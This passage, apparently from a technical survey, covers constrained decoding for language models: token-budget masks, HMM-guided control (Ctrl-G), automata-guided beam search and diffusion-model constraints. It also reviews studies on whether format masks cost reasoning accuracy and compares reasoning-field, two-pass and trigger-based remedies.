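| XGrammar | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Outlines | 36 | 33 | 22 |
| TruncProof, greedy decoding | 100 | 62 | 21 |
| TruncProof, beam search | 100 | 85 | 37 |
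| TruncProof, tree search | 100 | 86 | 58 |

The other methods failed mainly because the models used too many tokens on whitespace. Asking for compact output in the prompt raised the unconstrained model's result only to 8%. With greedy decoding, TruncProof finished every output but gave no more correct answers than Outlines, which finished about a third of its outputs. TruncProof's mask let the model continue as usual until it was close to the token limit, then forced the shortest legal ending. Search helped because it compares whole outputs, but tree search took 518 milliseconds per token, against 26 for greedy decoding.

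The obvious alternative is to allow more tokens. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) gave four other tools up to 4,096 tokens on the same 100 requests. With 512 tokens or more, 95% to 100% of the outputs were valid JSON, but only 79% to 93% followed the schema. They attribute the remaining failures to a lack of lookahead. That seems unlikely for most of them, because an output that parses has already closed its brackets. Incomplete enforcement of the schema is a more natural explanation.

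A large token budget can also slow generation. With SynCode and Llama 3.1 8B, the average time per output rose from 13 seconds at a limit of 512 tokens to 114 seconds at 4,096, although every output was valid at both limits. Some outputs evidently ran on for a long time, possibly because the model kept adding whitespace after the final brace, which leaves the JSON valid.

The SWYB system estimates the distance to acceptance for any automaton with a stack. It finished every output within 120 tokens, and all the JSON followed the schema. Preparation took 0.3 seconds for a typical JSON schema but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL with up to three nested queries.

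The SQL results also show that guaranteeing an ending can make the output worse. Without a constraint, 53.8% of Llama 3.1 8B's queries returned the right result. When SWYB followed a single candidate, every query was valid but only 22.1% were right. When it followed four at a time, 60.4% were right. Collura and colleagues explain that when the model's suggestion breaks the rule, the single-candidate version falls back on tokens from the automaton, which are often poor choices.

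### From possible endings to likely ones

A mask that checks only whether the required ending is still possible does not distinguish a natural ending from an absurd one. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a rule that a sentence must end with "in the park". The Guidance library, which uses this kind of mask, produced a garbled text about a silhouette, with the phrase added after a full stop. The paper's system, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

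The mask does not account for the probability that the output can still end validly after each possible next token. An exact correction for distortion also requires this probability. Ctrl-G estimates it with a hidden Markov model, which is a much simpler model of text than the language model. At each step, the hidden Markov model is in one of a fixed number of hidden states. That state alone determines the probabilities of the next token and the next state, so a program can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations without listing them.

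Ctrl-G works in three stages:

1. Sample millions of texts from the language model and train the hidden Markov model to imitate them. This process is called distillation.
2. Write the rule as a deterministic automaton.
3. Before generation, work backwards from the end of the budget to compute the chance of acceptance for every combination of hidden state and automaton state. During generation, multiply each token's probability by the resulting estimate and rescale.

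Write B_k(z, s) for the chance of acceptance with k tokens left, hidden state z and automaton state s. B_0 is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. For larger k,

B_k(z, s) = Σ p(z′ | z) × p(s → s′ | z′) × B_(k−1)(z′, s′),

where the sum runs over all next states z′ and s′, and p(s → s′ | z′) is the total probability of the tokens that take the automaton from s to s′. This is the earlier backward pass with probabilities in place of zeros and ones.

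Suppose the newspaper record has three tokens left, and the language model gives another word a probability of 0.95 and the quotation mark 0.05. The budget mask allows both, so the sentence will probably continue and then stop abruptly one token later. If the hidden Markov model estimates a 2% chance of a timely ending after another word and a 90% chance after the quotation mark, multiplying each probability by its estimate gives weights of 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. Normalizing these weights raises the quotation mark's probability to about 70%.

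The hidden Markov model needs training only once for each language model and then works with any rule. If it imitates the language model poorly, the text is worse but still follows the rule, because a token with no valid continuation still gets a weight of zero.

### Ctrl-G and GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on story writing, using the seven-billion-parameter model TULU2-7B and a hidden Markov model with about two billion parameters. The system had to continue a story or fill a gap in one. The rules required one to three key phrases, a word count within a given range, or both. They tested eight settings with 100 stories each. Three crowdworkers, who did not know the rules, rated each text from 1 to 5 for coherence and overall quality.

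| Task and rule | Quality, GPT-4 | Quality, Ctrl-G | Rule met, GPT-4 (%) | Rule met, Ctrl-G (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, no rule | 4.48 | 4.13 | – | – |
| Continue, key phrases | 4.44 | 3.98 | 56 | 100 |
| Continue, word count | 4.44 | 4.27 | 55 | 100 |
| Continue, both | 4.26 | 3.96 | 59 | 100 |
| Fill gap, no rule | 3.79 | 3.77 | – | – |
| Fill gap, key phrases | 3.33 | 3.56 | 60 | 100 |
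| Fill gap, word count | 3.53 | 3.73 | 20 | 100 |
| Fill gap, both | 3.10 | 3.59 | 27 | 100 |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations in every setting, but Ctrl-G did better at filling gaps under a rule, probably because it treats the text after the gap as part of the rule and steers its output towards it. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the share of texts that both met the rule and scored above 3. By that measure, Ctrl-G led GPT-4 by 92% to 56% on continuations and by 79% to 24% on gaps.

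The comparison favors Ctrl-G because the researchers drew 128 samples from every system and kept the most probable one, whether or not it met the rule. A short program could have counted the words, looked for the phrases and discarded the GPT-4 samples that failed, which would probably have closed much of the gap in rule-following. The ratings are also from 2024, and later models follow such instructions much better.

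### The 2026 product construction

Dang and colleagues observed that an automaton has the same mathematical structure as a hidden Markov model if its transitions are treated as hidden states. It can therefore be multiplied with the distilled model to give a single hidden Markov model, in which each hidden state pairs a hidden state of the distilled model with a transition of the automaton. If the automaton is deterministic, this product gives exactly the distilled model's distribution restricted to valid outputs. Because the program never builds the full table of pairs, the moves between states in each backward step take on the order of H²E + HE² operations instead of (HE)², where H is the number of hidden states in the distilled model and E is the number of transitions in the automaton.

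Unlike Ctrl-G, their version accepts nondeterministic automata and feeds its suggestions into sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights several partial outputs to correct the remaining distortion. They tested with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 function calls in JSON and 500 SQL queries. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Task | Partial outputs at a time | Ordinary mask | Product with hidden Markov model |
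|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 1 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| Function calls | 4 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Function calls | 16 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| SQL | 1 | 59.8 | 56.2 |
| SQL | 4 | 65.4 | 67.9 |
| SQL | 8 | 67.2 | 69.1 |

These gains are small. Two points on the SQL test amount to ten queries, and the budget mask alone reached 69.0% with eight partial outputs, so the hidden Markov model added almost nothing in that setting. With one partial output, it made the SQL results worse because nothing corrected its errors. On function calls, some of the gain comes from finishing the output, because ordinary masking left nearly 5% of the JSON calls invalid.

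The probabilities help more in ordinary prose. On CommonGen, which asks the model to write a natural sentence containing three to five given keywords, Dang and colleagues report that using the probabilities with GPT-2 Large works substantially better than ordinary masking. Reachability gives little guidance here because almost any sentence can still fit another keyword until just before it ends.

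The slowdown depends on the size of the hidden Markov model. With 1,024 hidden states, generation took 3.1 times as long per token as without a constraint, and with 16,384 it took 10.2 times as long. The smaller model may still be worth the slowdown, because with four partial outputs it got 70.2% of the function calls right, slightly more than ordinary masking did with 16. Distillation took about two hours on a graphics processor to generate the samples and up to three more hours for training.

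### Steering by distance

Automata-guided beam search (ABS), previously called *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025), needs no second model. It calculates the fewest tokens needed to get from each state of the automaton to acceptance. Beam search then drops any partial output that needs more tokens than it has left. It also raises the score of every token that brings the output closer to acceptance, moving that score part of the way towards the best score available at that step.

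The size of this push grows as the deadline approaches. In its simplest form, with distance d and r tokens left, it is

a + (1 − a) × min(1, d/r),

where a is a minimum that the user chooses. With a = 0.5 and a distance of four tokens, the score moves 62.5% of the way when 16 tokens are left, 90% when five are left, and all the way when four are left. The model can choose its words fairly freely at first and has to start working in the missing keywords later.

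On CommonGen, both ABS and Ctrl-G included every keyword. With GPT-2 Large and no keyword training, ABS scored 47.9 on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human reference sentences, and Ctrl-G scored 32.1. ABS was slightly behind on two other measures, CIDEr (15.7 against 16.0) and SPICE (29.3 against 30.8). Its large BLEU-4 lead should be treated with caution, because the other measures don't show it and the Ctrl-G scores came from the earlier paper, not a new run, so the two groups may have calculated BLEU differently. The speed comparison is more direct, with ABS taking 0.74 seconds per sentence and Ctrl-G 3.49 with four beams. With 128 beams, the gap narrowed to 9.5 against 12.0 seconds.

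A harder version of the task required the keywords to appear in a fixed order. GPT-4 did this in 83.3% of its sentences, GPT-4o in 73.9%, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 99.8%. Llama 8B with ABS reached 100%, with quality scores close to those of the larger models. For a rule this simple, the guarantee added little to what o1 could already do, but it let a much smaller model meet the rule.

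### Models that fill in many positions at once

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, rather than writing from left to right. They choose the token for each position independently, then blank out the less certain tokens and refill them. The row has a fixed length, so generation always stops, but the independent choices can be invalid together. Suppose the output must be one digit and one decimal point in either order, such as "1." or ".1". A model may choose a point for the first position because of ".1" and another for the second because of "1.", and produce "..".

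In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) solve this with another backward pass. For every position and state, the program adds up the probability of all token sequences that lead from there to acceptance. It then draws each token in proportion to the token's own probability times the total for the state it reaches. Suppose the first position has "1" with probability 0.6 and "." with 0.4, and the second has "1" with 0.3 and "." with 0.7. The two valid strings, "1." and ".1", have probabilities 0.42 and 0.12, so the program draws them 78% and 22% of the time.

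No hidden Markov model is necessary, because the positions are independent within a single step and the totals are exact. Over all steps, the result only approximates the model's conditioned distribution, because the program applies the rule to each step separately.

They tested two models on live user requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The table gives the percentage of correct calls.

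| Model and format | Greedy, no constraint | Greedy, constraint | Sampling, no constraint | Sampling, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, JSON | 63.9 | 71.5 | 22.3 | 69.0 |
| Dream-7B, Python | 22.4 | 69.7 | 2.8 | 67.8 |
| LLaDA-8B, JSON | 59.6 | 65.6 | 56.6 | 63.3 |
| LLaDA-8B, Python | 50.3 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 63.0 |

Dream's accuracy in JSON fell from 63.9% under greedy decoding to 22.3% under random sampling, mostly because the share of valid outputs fell from 86.7% to 31.2%. The constraint recovered nearly all of the loss. LLaDA lost only three points under sampling, so not all diffusion models share this weakness.

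The constraint also improves the order in which the model fills the blanks. When the program chose which tokens to keep using their probabilities under the constraint instead of the model's original probabilities, Dream's accuracy in Python format rose from 61.5% to 69.7%. Both models scored 100% on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown with the constraint, but the automaton for that puzzle accepts only calculations that reach the target, so the score doesn't measure the models' arithmetic ability.

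A simple backward pass processes positions one at a time and more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon reduced the extra time to 4% by sampling the automaton's state at the middle of the sequence first, then at the middle of each half, and so on, so a GPU can process many positions in parallel.

### Strict rules and fluent text

The ratings for Ctrl-G show roughly how each kind of rule affects quality. Requiring key phrases lowered the average rating by 0.15 points for continuations and 0.21 for gaps. A word count raised it by 0.14 for continuations and lowered it by 0.04 for gaps. Both rules together lowered it by 0.17 and 0.18, about as much as key phrases alone. A length limit thus seems to have little effect on quality if the system can plan for it, while required phrases seem to lower quality slightly because they may not suit the story. Ctrl-G also met every rule on CommonGen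 examples with six to nine keywords, and Zhang and colleagues report that quality stayed high. These texts were all short, so they provide little evidence about rules that have to hold over several pages.

Pushing the model to end early moves the text further from its usual wording. In SWYB, as in ABS, a user can raise the minimum push to satisfy the rule sooner or lower it to stay closer to that wording. The hard limit applies at every setting.

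Some requirements can't be written as an automaton. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "he's got some attitude!", which is snarky although none of its words is. The paper's method drafts a continuation for each likely next token, uses a classifier to estimate how likely texts similar to the draft are to have the desired tone, and lowers the token's probability if that chance is small. The paper reports that outputs met requirements on toxicity, sentiment and topic with a probability above 95%, without a loss of quality. This soft penalty provides no guarantee, and it inherits the classifier's mistakes. A hard rule against a list of insults is certain to exclude them, but it allows rude sentences that don't use them.

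Ahmed and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, as many of these studies do. Its lowest value, 1, means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Perplexity takes little compute, but it measures how predictable a text is, not how good it is, so even an endless run of spaces can score well. Kato and Tarashima found that outputs SynCode had cut off at the token limit had lower perplexity than the reference answers. Beam search also made some older methods worse in their test. XGrammar's share of valid outputs fell from 5% to 1%, probably because the search selected highly probable texts that never finished.

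Perplexity can also rank complete outputs in the wrong order. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote SQL in the tests of SWYB, sampling several queries and discarding the invalid ones gave an average perplexity of 10.4, and 61.5% of the queries returned the right result. SWYB with a single candidate had a lower, and so better, perplexity of 4.1, but only 22.2% of its queries were right. Where a program can run the output or compare it with a known answer, that test is a far better guide than perplexity. For prose, BLEU and similar measures penalize good sentences that differ from the references, so human ratings are worth their extra cost.

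## Whether the constraint costs accuracy, and where the reasoning should go

Language models solve multi-step problems more reliably when they write out the steps before giving an answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought reasoning. Asking for a format may lead the model to write fewer steps, and the mask that enforces the format may leave no place to write them. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much constrained decoding reduces accuracy, largely because their experiments mixed these two effects and scored the answers differently.

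### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with JSON and similar formats on five models. The reasoning tasks included the GSM8K school mathematics problems, joining the last letters of four names, and tracking objects as people swap them. Accuracy on these tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, solved 76% of the GSM8K problems in free text but 49% when the prompt asked for a particular JSON schema. On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 diagnoses.

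Much of this evidence does not come from tests of masks. The fall to 49% came from an instruction in the prompt, with no mask. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 response to the last-letter task put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer feature, which enforces a schema. With the feature on, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on last letters, compared with 83.1%. Both differences are smaller than the variation in free-text scores across prompt wordings.

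In November 2024, .txt, which develops Outlines and sells structured generation, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prompts were not equivalent. One prompt in the JSON condition told the model to use "the tool" without identifying a tool or mentioning JSON or a schema. The free-text condition also used a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answers. On one set of recorded outputs, this method gave an accuracy of 57%, while a strict search for the wording requested in the prompt gave 35%.

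Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with clearer prompts and a reasoning field before the answer. The model scored 78% with the constraint and 77% without it on GSM8K, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on swapped objects. The last-letter test has 150 questions, so the four-point difference is six questions. The reruns show that a sensible schema doesn't have to hurt this model's accuracy, but they are weak evidence that it helps. The complaint about the prompts is better supported. In their January 2026 paper on delaying the constraint, Nguyen and colleagues found further faults in the 2024 prompts, one of which listed seven options but told the model to choose from four.

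### The same prompt with and without the mask

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The formats had one part for the reasoning and another for the answer. The main comparison had three conditions:

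1. The model sees only the question and answers in free text.
2. The prompt also describes the format and gives examples.
3. The prompt is the same as in condition 2, and a mask enforces the format.

The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second is due to the request, and any further drop in the third is due to the mask. In the six open-weight models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present without the mask.

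The next table averages over three versions of the prompt, so its figures differ slightly from those above. The last two columns give the change from free text in percentage points.

| Model | Free text (% correct) | Format request | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
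| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The mask has a larger effect in some settings than its average suggests. On competition mathematics, the six open-weight models lost an average of 6.6 points from being asked to answer in JSON and another 4.3 from the mask.

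The three newer closed models, at the bottom of the table, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano coped well with a JSON mask, but its accuracy fell sharply under masks for the other formats. On competition mathematics in XML, it scored 59 points below its free-text result. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a remark about proceeding to solve the problem, and its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. With the same prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano solved 86.7% of the problems, while GPT-5.4 nano solved 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had trained the newer model for structured output mainly in JSON. A model that handles one masked format well may therefore not handle another.

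The request for structured output seems to reduce accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 paired answers, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the free-text answer to the same question. Answers that were right in free text most often became wrong when the structured version was much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, and some answers would have changed anyway, since the models sampled at temperature 1 and answered each question once. But the pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask, which is consistent with most of the loss occurring before masking.

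Asking five models to write directly in LaTeX also lowered their scores on a writing test by 5 to 16 points. Removing the markup barely changed the scores, so the judge, another language model, was probably not just penalizing the markup.

### A proof that the mask does no harm

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up to the January paper by the same group, proves that a mask can't lower accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning before the answer, and the format that counts as correct all stay fixed.

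The proof follows from the product formula, by which masking never makes a valid output less likely. So if the correct answer is valid, then given the same reasoning, the model is at least as likely to write it with the mask as without. It is more likely to write it if the mask blocks any token the model might have chosen while writing the answer.

Suppose the correct answer is 28, and the model gives "28" a probability of 0.70, "about 28" 0.20 and "27" 0.10, treating each answer as one token. If only a bare number counts as correct, accuracy without a mask is 70%. A mask that allows only digits rules out "about 28" and raises accuracy to 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%. The probability of "27" also rises, from 10% to 12.5%, but by fewer percentage points than that of "28".

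Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the layout and lets the answer field hold any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer to possible values, such as exactly four letters when the task is to join the last letters of four names. A reasoning constraint restricts the steps that lead to the answer. In most tests the prompt asked for free reasoning followed by a short JSON answer, or for a single JSON object with both. These are the percentages correct on last letters when the model reasoned freely first:

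| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

Llama's gain of 17.4 points is the largest from a validity constraint. Some of these gains come from correcting wrong answers. In one case the model listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya", and the four-letter rule made it write "oyaa". Other gains come only from changes in formatting, as when "h e n e" became "hene", where a person would have accepted either form.

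The format constraint alone added little accuracy where models already followed the layout. It did not lower average accuracy in any of the 40 comparisons, which covered ten models, two versions of the task and both layouts.

The only reasoning constraint tested forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on GSM8K from 75.8% to 77.7%. On the 2026 problems from AIME, an American competition, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9% to 84.3% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2% to 55.6%. Neither AIME result is firm, because the runs varied by several points. The proof doesn't guarantee a gain from constraining reasoning, because the constraint may remove good lines of thought along with bad ones.

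### How far the proof reaches

The proof takes the reasoning as given, so it applies directly when the model reasons first and the mask starts afterwards. When the reasoning sits in a JSON field, the mask also constrains the reasoning, because the output must begin with a brace and a field name, and every quotation mark within the reasoning needs a backslash. The model may then reason differently, and no theorem guarantees that it will reason equally well. The proof also holds the prompt fixed, so it doesn't cover any accuracy lost by asking for the format.

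The rule must also accept the correct answer. When Nguyen and colleagues had models classify film reviews but blocked the words "Positive" and "Negative" and allowed only near-synonyms, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. The rule must accept the answer in the tokens the model would use, too, because a mask that forces token boundaries can block a correct answer.

The proof is about average accuracy under random sampling, while most of the paper's tests used greedy decoding. This difference is harmless because if the most probable token at every step already produces an accepted answer, the mask leaves the output unchanged and can't make a correct answer wrong.

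A more serious limitation is that the proof counts only one string as correct. Suppose the answer is one half, and the model outputs "1/2" with probability 50%, "0.5" with 40% and "2" with 10%. A grader who accepts either form of one half would mark the model right 90% of the time. A mask that allows only decimal notation blocks "1/2" and leaves "0.5" and "2", so accuracy falls to 40 / (40 + 10) = 80%. If the grader accepts only decimals, the proof still holds, because the mask raises accuracy from 40% to 80%.

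### Strict and lenient scoring

The two studies from 2026 graded unparseable output in opposite ways. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning separately from compliance with the format. If an output didn't parse, a program searched it for the answer anyway, and for competition mathematics a language model judged whether the response was equivalent to the known solution. Nguyen and colleagues marked any answer they couldn't parse as wrong. They also rejected correct JSON inside a code fence, the backtick lines that chat models often put around code, because the prompt hadn't asked for one.

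Strict scoring can exaggerate the mask's benefit. Gemma 2 9B solved 0% of the GSM8K problems in JSON without a mask and 86.7% with format and validity constraints. Its arithmetic ability was the same in both cases, but only 0.2% of its outputs parsed without the mask.

In *The Format Tax*, the mask raised the share of valid outputs across the six open-weight models from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy under lenient scoring fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. The paper's data also allow a rough estimate of accuracy under strict scoring. If each model's valid and invalid outputs were right equally often, the mask would raise strict accuracy from about 33% to 52%, a gain of almost 20 points.

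So the scoring rule can account for most of the apparent conflict over the mask. It can't fully explain the remaining 1.6 points, since the mask in that study also acted on the reasoning. The studies also used different models, temperatures and tasks, and separating these causes would require regrading the same outputs both ways. Their results agree that the larger effect, the gap between free text and JSON, comes mainly from what the prompt asks for.

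Strict scoring is appropriate when the program reading the output would crash on a code fence, but it exaggerates the mask's contribution if a few lines of code can remove the fence.

### When the rule leaves no room for reasoning

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, ran nearly the same three-way comparison as *The Format Tax* and got the opposite result. These are the percentages correct on the same set of 500 competition problems:

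| Model | Free text | Format request | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Reddy and colleagues tested six models and found that asking for the format lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while masking lowered it by another 9 to 28. They conclude that masking is the main cause of the loss.

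The schema is a better explanation. In the worked example, it has a single field, for the final answer. Without the mask, a model that sees this schema can still work through the problem before writing the JSON, but with the mask it has to answer at once. The example problem is to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, and under the mask the model answers 27, the value of 2x − 1 after the first step. The correct answer, 14, takes two more steps. If the other mathematics problems used the same schema, the experiment measured the accuracy lost by preventing the model from reasoning first, rather than any other effect of the mask.

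*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why removing the model's written reasoning can reduce accuracy. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. If the rule accepts only "yes" and "no", the model has to reach its answer in a single pass. Earlier work had shown that one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Most theorists believe that this class excludes some fairly simple problems, such as deciding whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets.

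Written reasoning lifts the limit, because each token adds another pass and the model can read its earlier results. For any computation that takes t steps, some model can reproduce it by writing a number of tokens proportional to t. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this remains true under a mask if the grammar includes a suitable reasoning section before the answer.

The argument covers only rules with finitely many valid outputs. It describes what happens as inputs grow without bound, and it shows that a suitable model exists, not that any trained model reasons this well. The same limit also applies to an unconstrained model that answers immediately. The paper's experiments support this. When nine models wrote formulas for word problems without reasoning first, the mask changed their accuracy by between −1 and +5 points.

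### A reasoning field

The simplest remedy is to add a field for the reasoning and put it before the answer. The automaton then enforces the order, which would have prevented the GPT-3.5 failure of 2024. Kurt's schema for last letters has two fields:

1. "reasoning", a text of at most 250 characters.
2. "answer", exactly four capital letters.

This takes one call and works with any service that preserves the order of the fields. The prompt should show the same schema with a filled-in example. A length limit prevents rambling but can also cut off a long calculation, so 250 characters would be a poor choice for competition mathematics.

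A reasoning field in the JSON doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. Nguyen and colleagues compared this approach with two methods that keep the reasoning outside the JSON. All three methods ended with format and validity constraints. The table gives the percentage correct for each.

| Model and task | Reasoning field | Free reasoning, then mask | Second formatting pass |
|---|---|---|---|
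| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.8 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 63.4 | 75.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 91.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 2.0 | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, last letters | 9.8 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, last letters | 79.6 | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, last letters | 88.9 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

Small and old models did very badly on last letters with the field. Qwen3-1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens, less than half as many as when it reasoned freely, so it probably skipped steps. The newer and larger models lost only a few points, and Qwen3-8B did best with the field. Llama scored 2%, but Kurt got 77% from the same model with a worked example in the prompt, so the example may well matter more than the field.

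### A second formatting pass

A developer can also split the work into two calls, as Tam and colleagues already proposed in 2024:

1. Ask the question with no mention of a format, and let the model answer in free text.
2. Give this answer to the same model or another one, and ask for it in the required format, with a mask.

In *The Format Tax*, using a second call beat doing everything in one pass by an average of 6.8 points. It was significantly better in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two. It often scored slightly higher than free text, possibly because the second call completed or corrected some answers. For writing in LaTeX, it recovered most of the lost quality.

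The two-step method uses roughly twice as many tokens and takes longer. The second model can also introduce errors or, less visibly, correct errors in the first answer, which hides how good that answer was. Nguyen and colleagues found that formatting models without a mask sometimes added phrases such as "the final answer that matches the given list" before a diagnosis, which made the diagnosis harder to extract. The mask in step 2 prevents this.

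Reddy and colleagues developed this method further under the name draft-conditioned constrained decoding. Their general version works with several drafts:

1. Generate one or more drafts without a mask.
2. For each draft, put it in the context and generate the structured output with the mask.
3. Add up the logarithms of the allowed masses for each output, and return the output with the highest total.

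Average accuracy across six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% under ordinary masking to 43.5% with a single draft. Llama 3.2 1B rose from 15.2% to 39.0% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-14B from 86.4% to 95.2%. If the ordinary mask left no room for reasoning, these gains mostly show how much reasoning helps, and a comparison with a reasoning field would better measure the effect of the draft itself.

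Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher allowed masses, since the model finds an opening brace far more likely once a draft is in place. But every valid output must contain a compulsory brace, so a low allowed mass there scales all their probabilities equally and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The draft more likely helps because it contains the solution. For the same reason, the score in step 3 is a doubtful guide to the best draft, as it measures how readily the format follows rather than whether the solution is right. Taking a vote among the drafts, then making one masked pass, is safer. With 13 drafts, the vote raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 78% to 83%.

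### Free reasoning until a trigger

The method of the January paper, In-Writing, needs only one call. Nguyen and colleagues leave the mask off while the model reasons and switch it on when a trigger token appears:

1. Generate tokens without a mask, up to a limit such as 600.
2. When the model picks the trigger token, don't add it to the text. Switch the mask on instead.
3. Continue with the mask until the automaton reaches the end of the format.

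Accuracy can depend heavily on what triggers the constraint. If the trigger is an opening brace, a natural choice for JSON, the mask can interrupt the reasoning and force an answer, because models also write braces in the middle of calculations, especially in mathematical notation. This premature triggering is easy to spot because the reasoning stops before it reaches a conclusion. Qwen3.5-9B solved 61.9% of the GSM8K problems when the brace was one of the triggers and 93.4% when the end token was the only trigger. Llama 3 8B scored 77.9% either way, so a test on one model won't necessarily reveal the problem.

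The JSON adds 5 to 20 tokens to the output, far fewer than a second call would. The mask can still corrupt the final answer. In one example, the model concluded that the answer was $52,500 and then wrote 52 in the answer field, probably because a rule for whole numbers blocked the comma after "52". (The correct answer was 25,000, so the model was wrong before the mask was applied.) This kind of error occurs when a mask accepts the start of an answer but forbids its usual continuation. Comparing the reasoning's conclusion with the answer field catches such mismatches.

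Many recent models can also write hidden reasoning before their visible output, which gives a similar separation without a special decoding program. In *The Format Tax*, turning on hidden reasoning improved constrained results significantly in 43 of 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, and made them worse in 11, mostly on logic puzzles. It did not help with writing, where the model has to compose the text itself inside the format.

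### Switching back and forth

CRANE lets the model alternate between free text and the constrained language. The prompt teaches it to put formal expressions between two delimiters, << and >>:

1. Generate freely until the text contains <<.
2. Apply the mask for the formal language until the model writes >>.
3. Switch the mask off and return to step 1, until the model ends its output.

This method suits tasks whose reasoning contains several formulas that must each be well formed. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% on word problems whose answer is a formula, compared with 29% for free reasoning without a mask and 29% for a mask without reasoning. On translating passages into formal logic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46% with the method, compared with 32% for free reasoning and 39% for a mask whose grammar allowed reasoning in comments.

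CRANE can't ensure that the model ever writes the opening delimiter, so the output may lack a formal answer. On the word problems, 88% to 100% of its answers parsed, depending on the model. The January paper reports much higher accuracy for In-Writing on these problems, such as 59% against CRANE's 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison isn't fair, because Nguyen and colleagues graded their own results by hand and treated different kinds of division and rounding as equal, while Banerjee and colleagues had a program check whether the formulas were equivalent. But the January paper does identify a real weakness in CRANE, whose grammar had no round() function, so the model couldn't use it even in intermediate formulas.

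### Choosing a method

For tasks that need little reasoning, such as sorting messages into categories or copying a date from a letter, a mask from the first token is usually fine. It takes one short call, and a validity constraint can improve accuracy with almost no downside. Letting the model reason first is still worthwhile. When Qwen3-8B had to choose among 150 categories in Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, reasoning first recovered the accuracy lost under the constraint.

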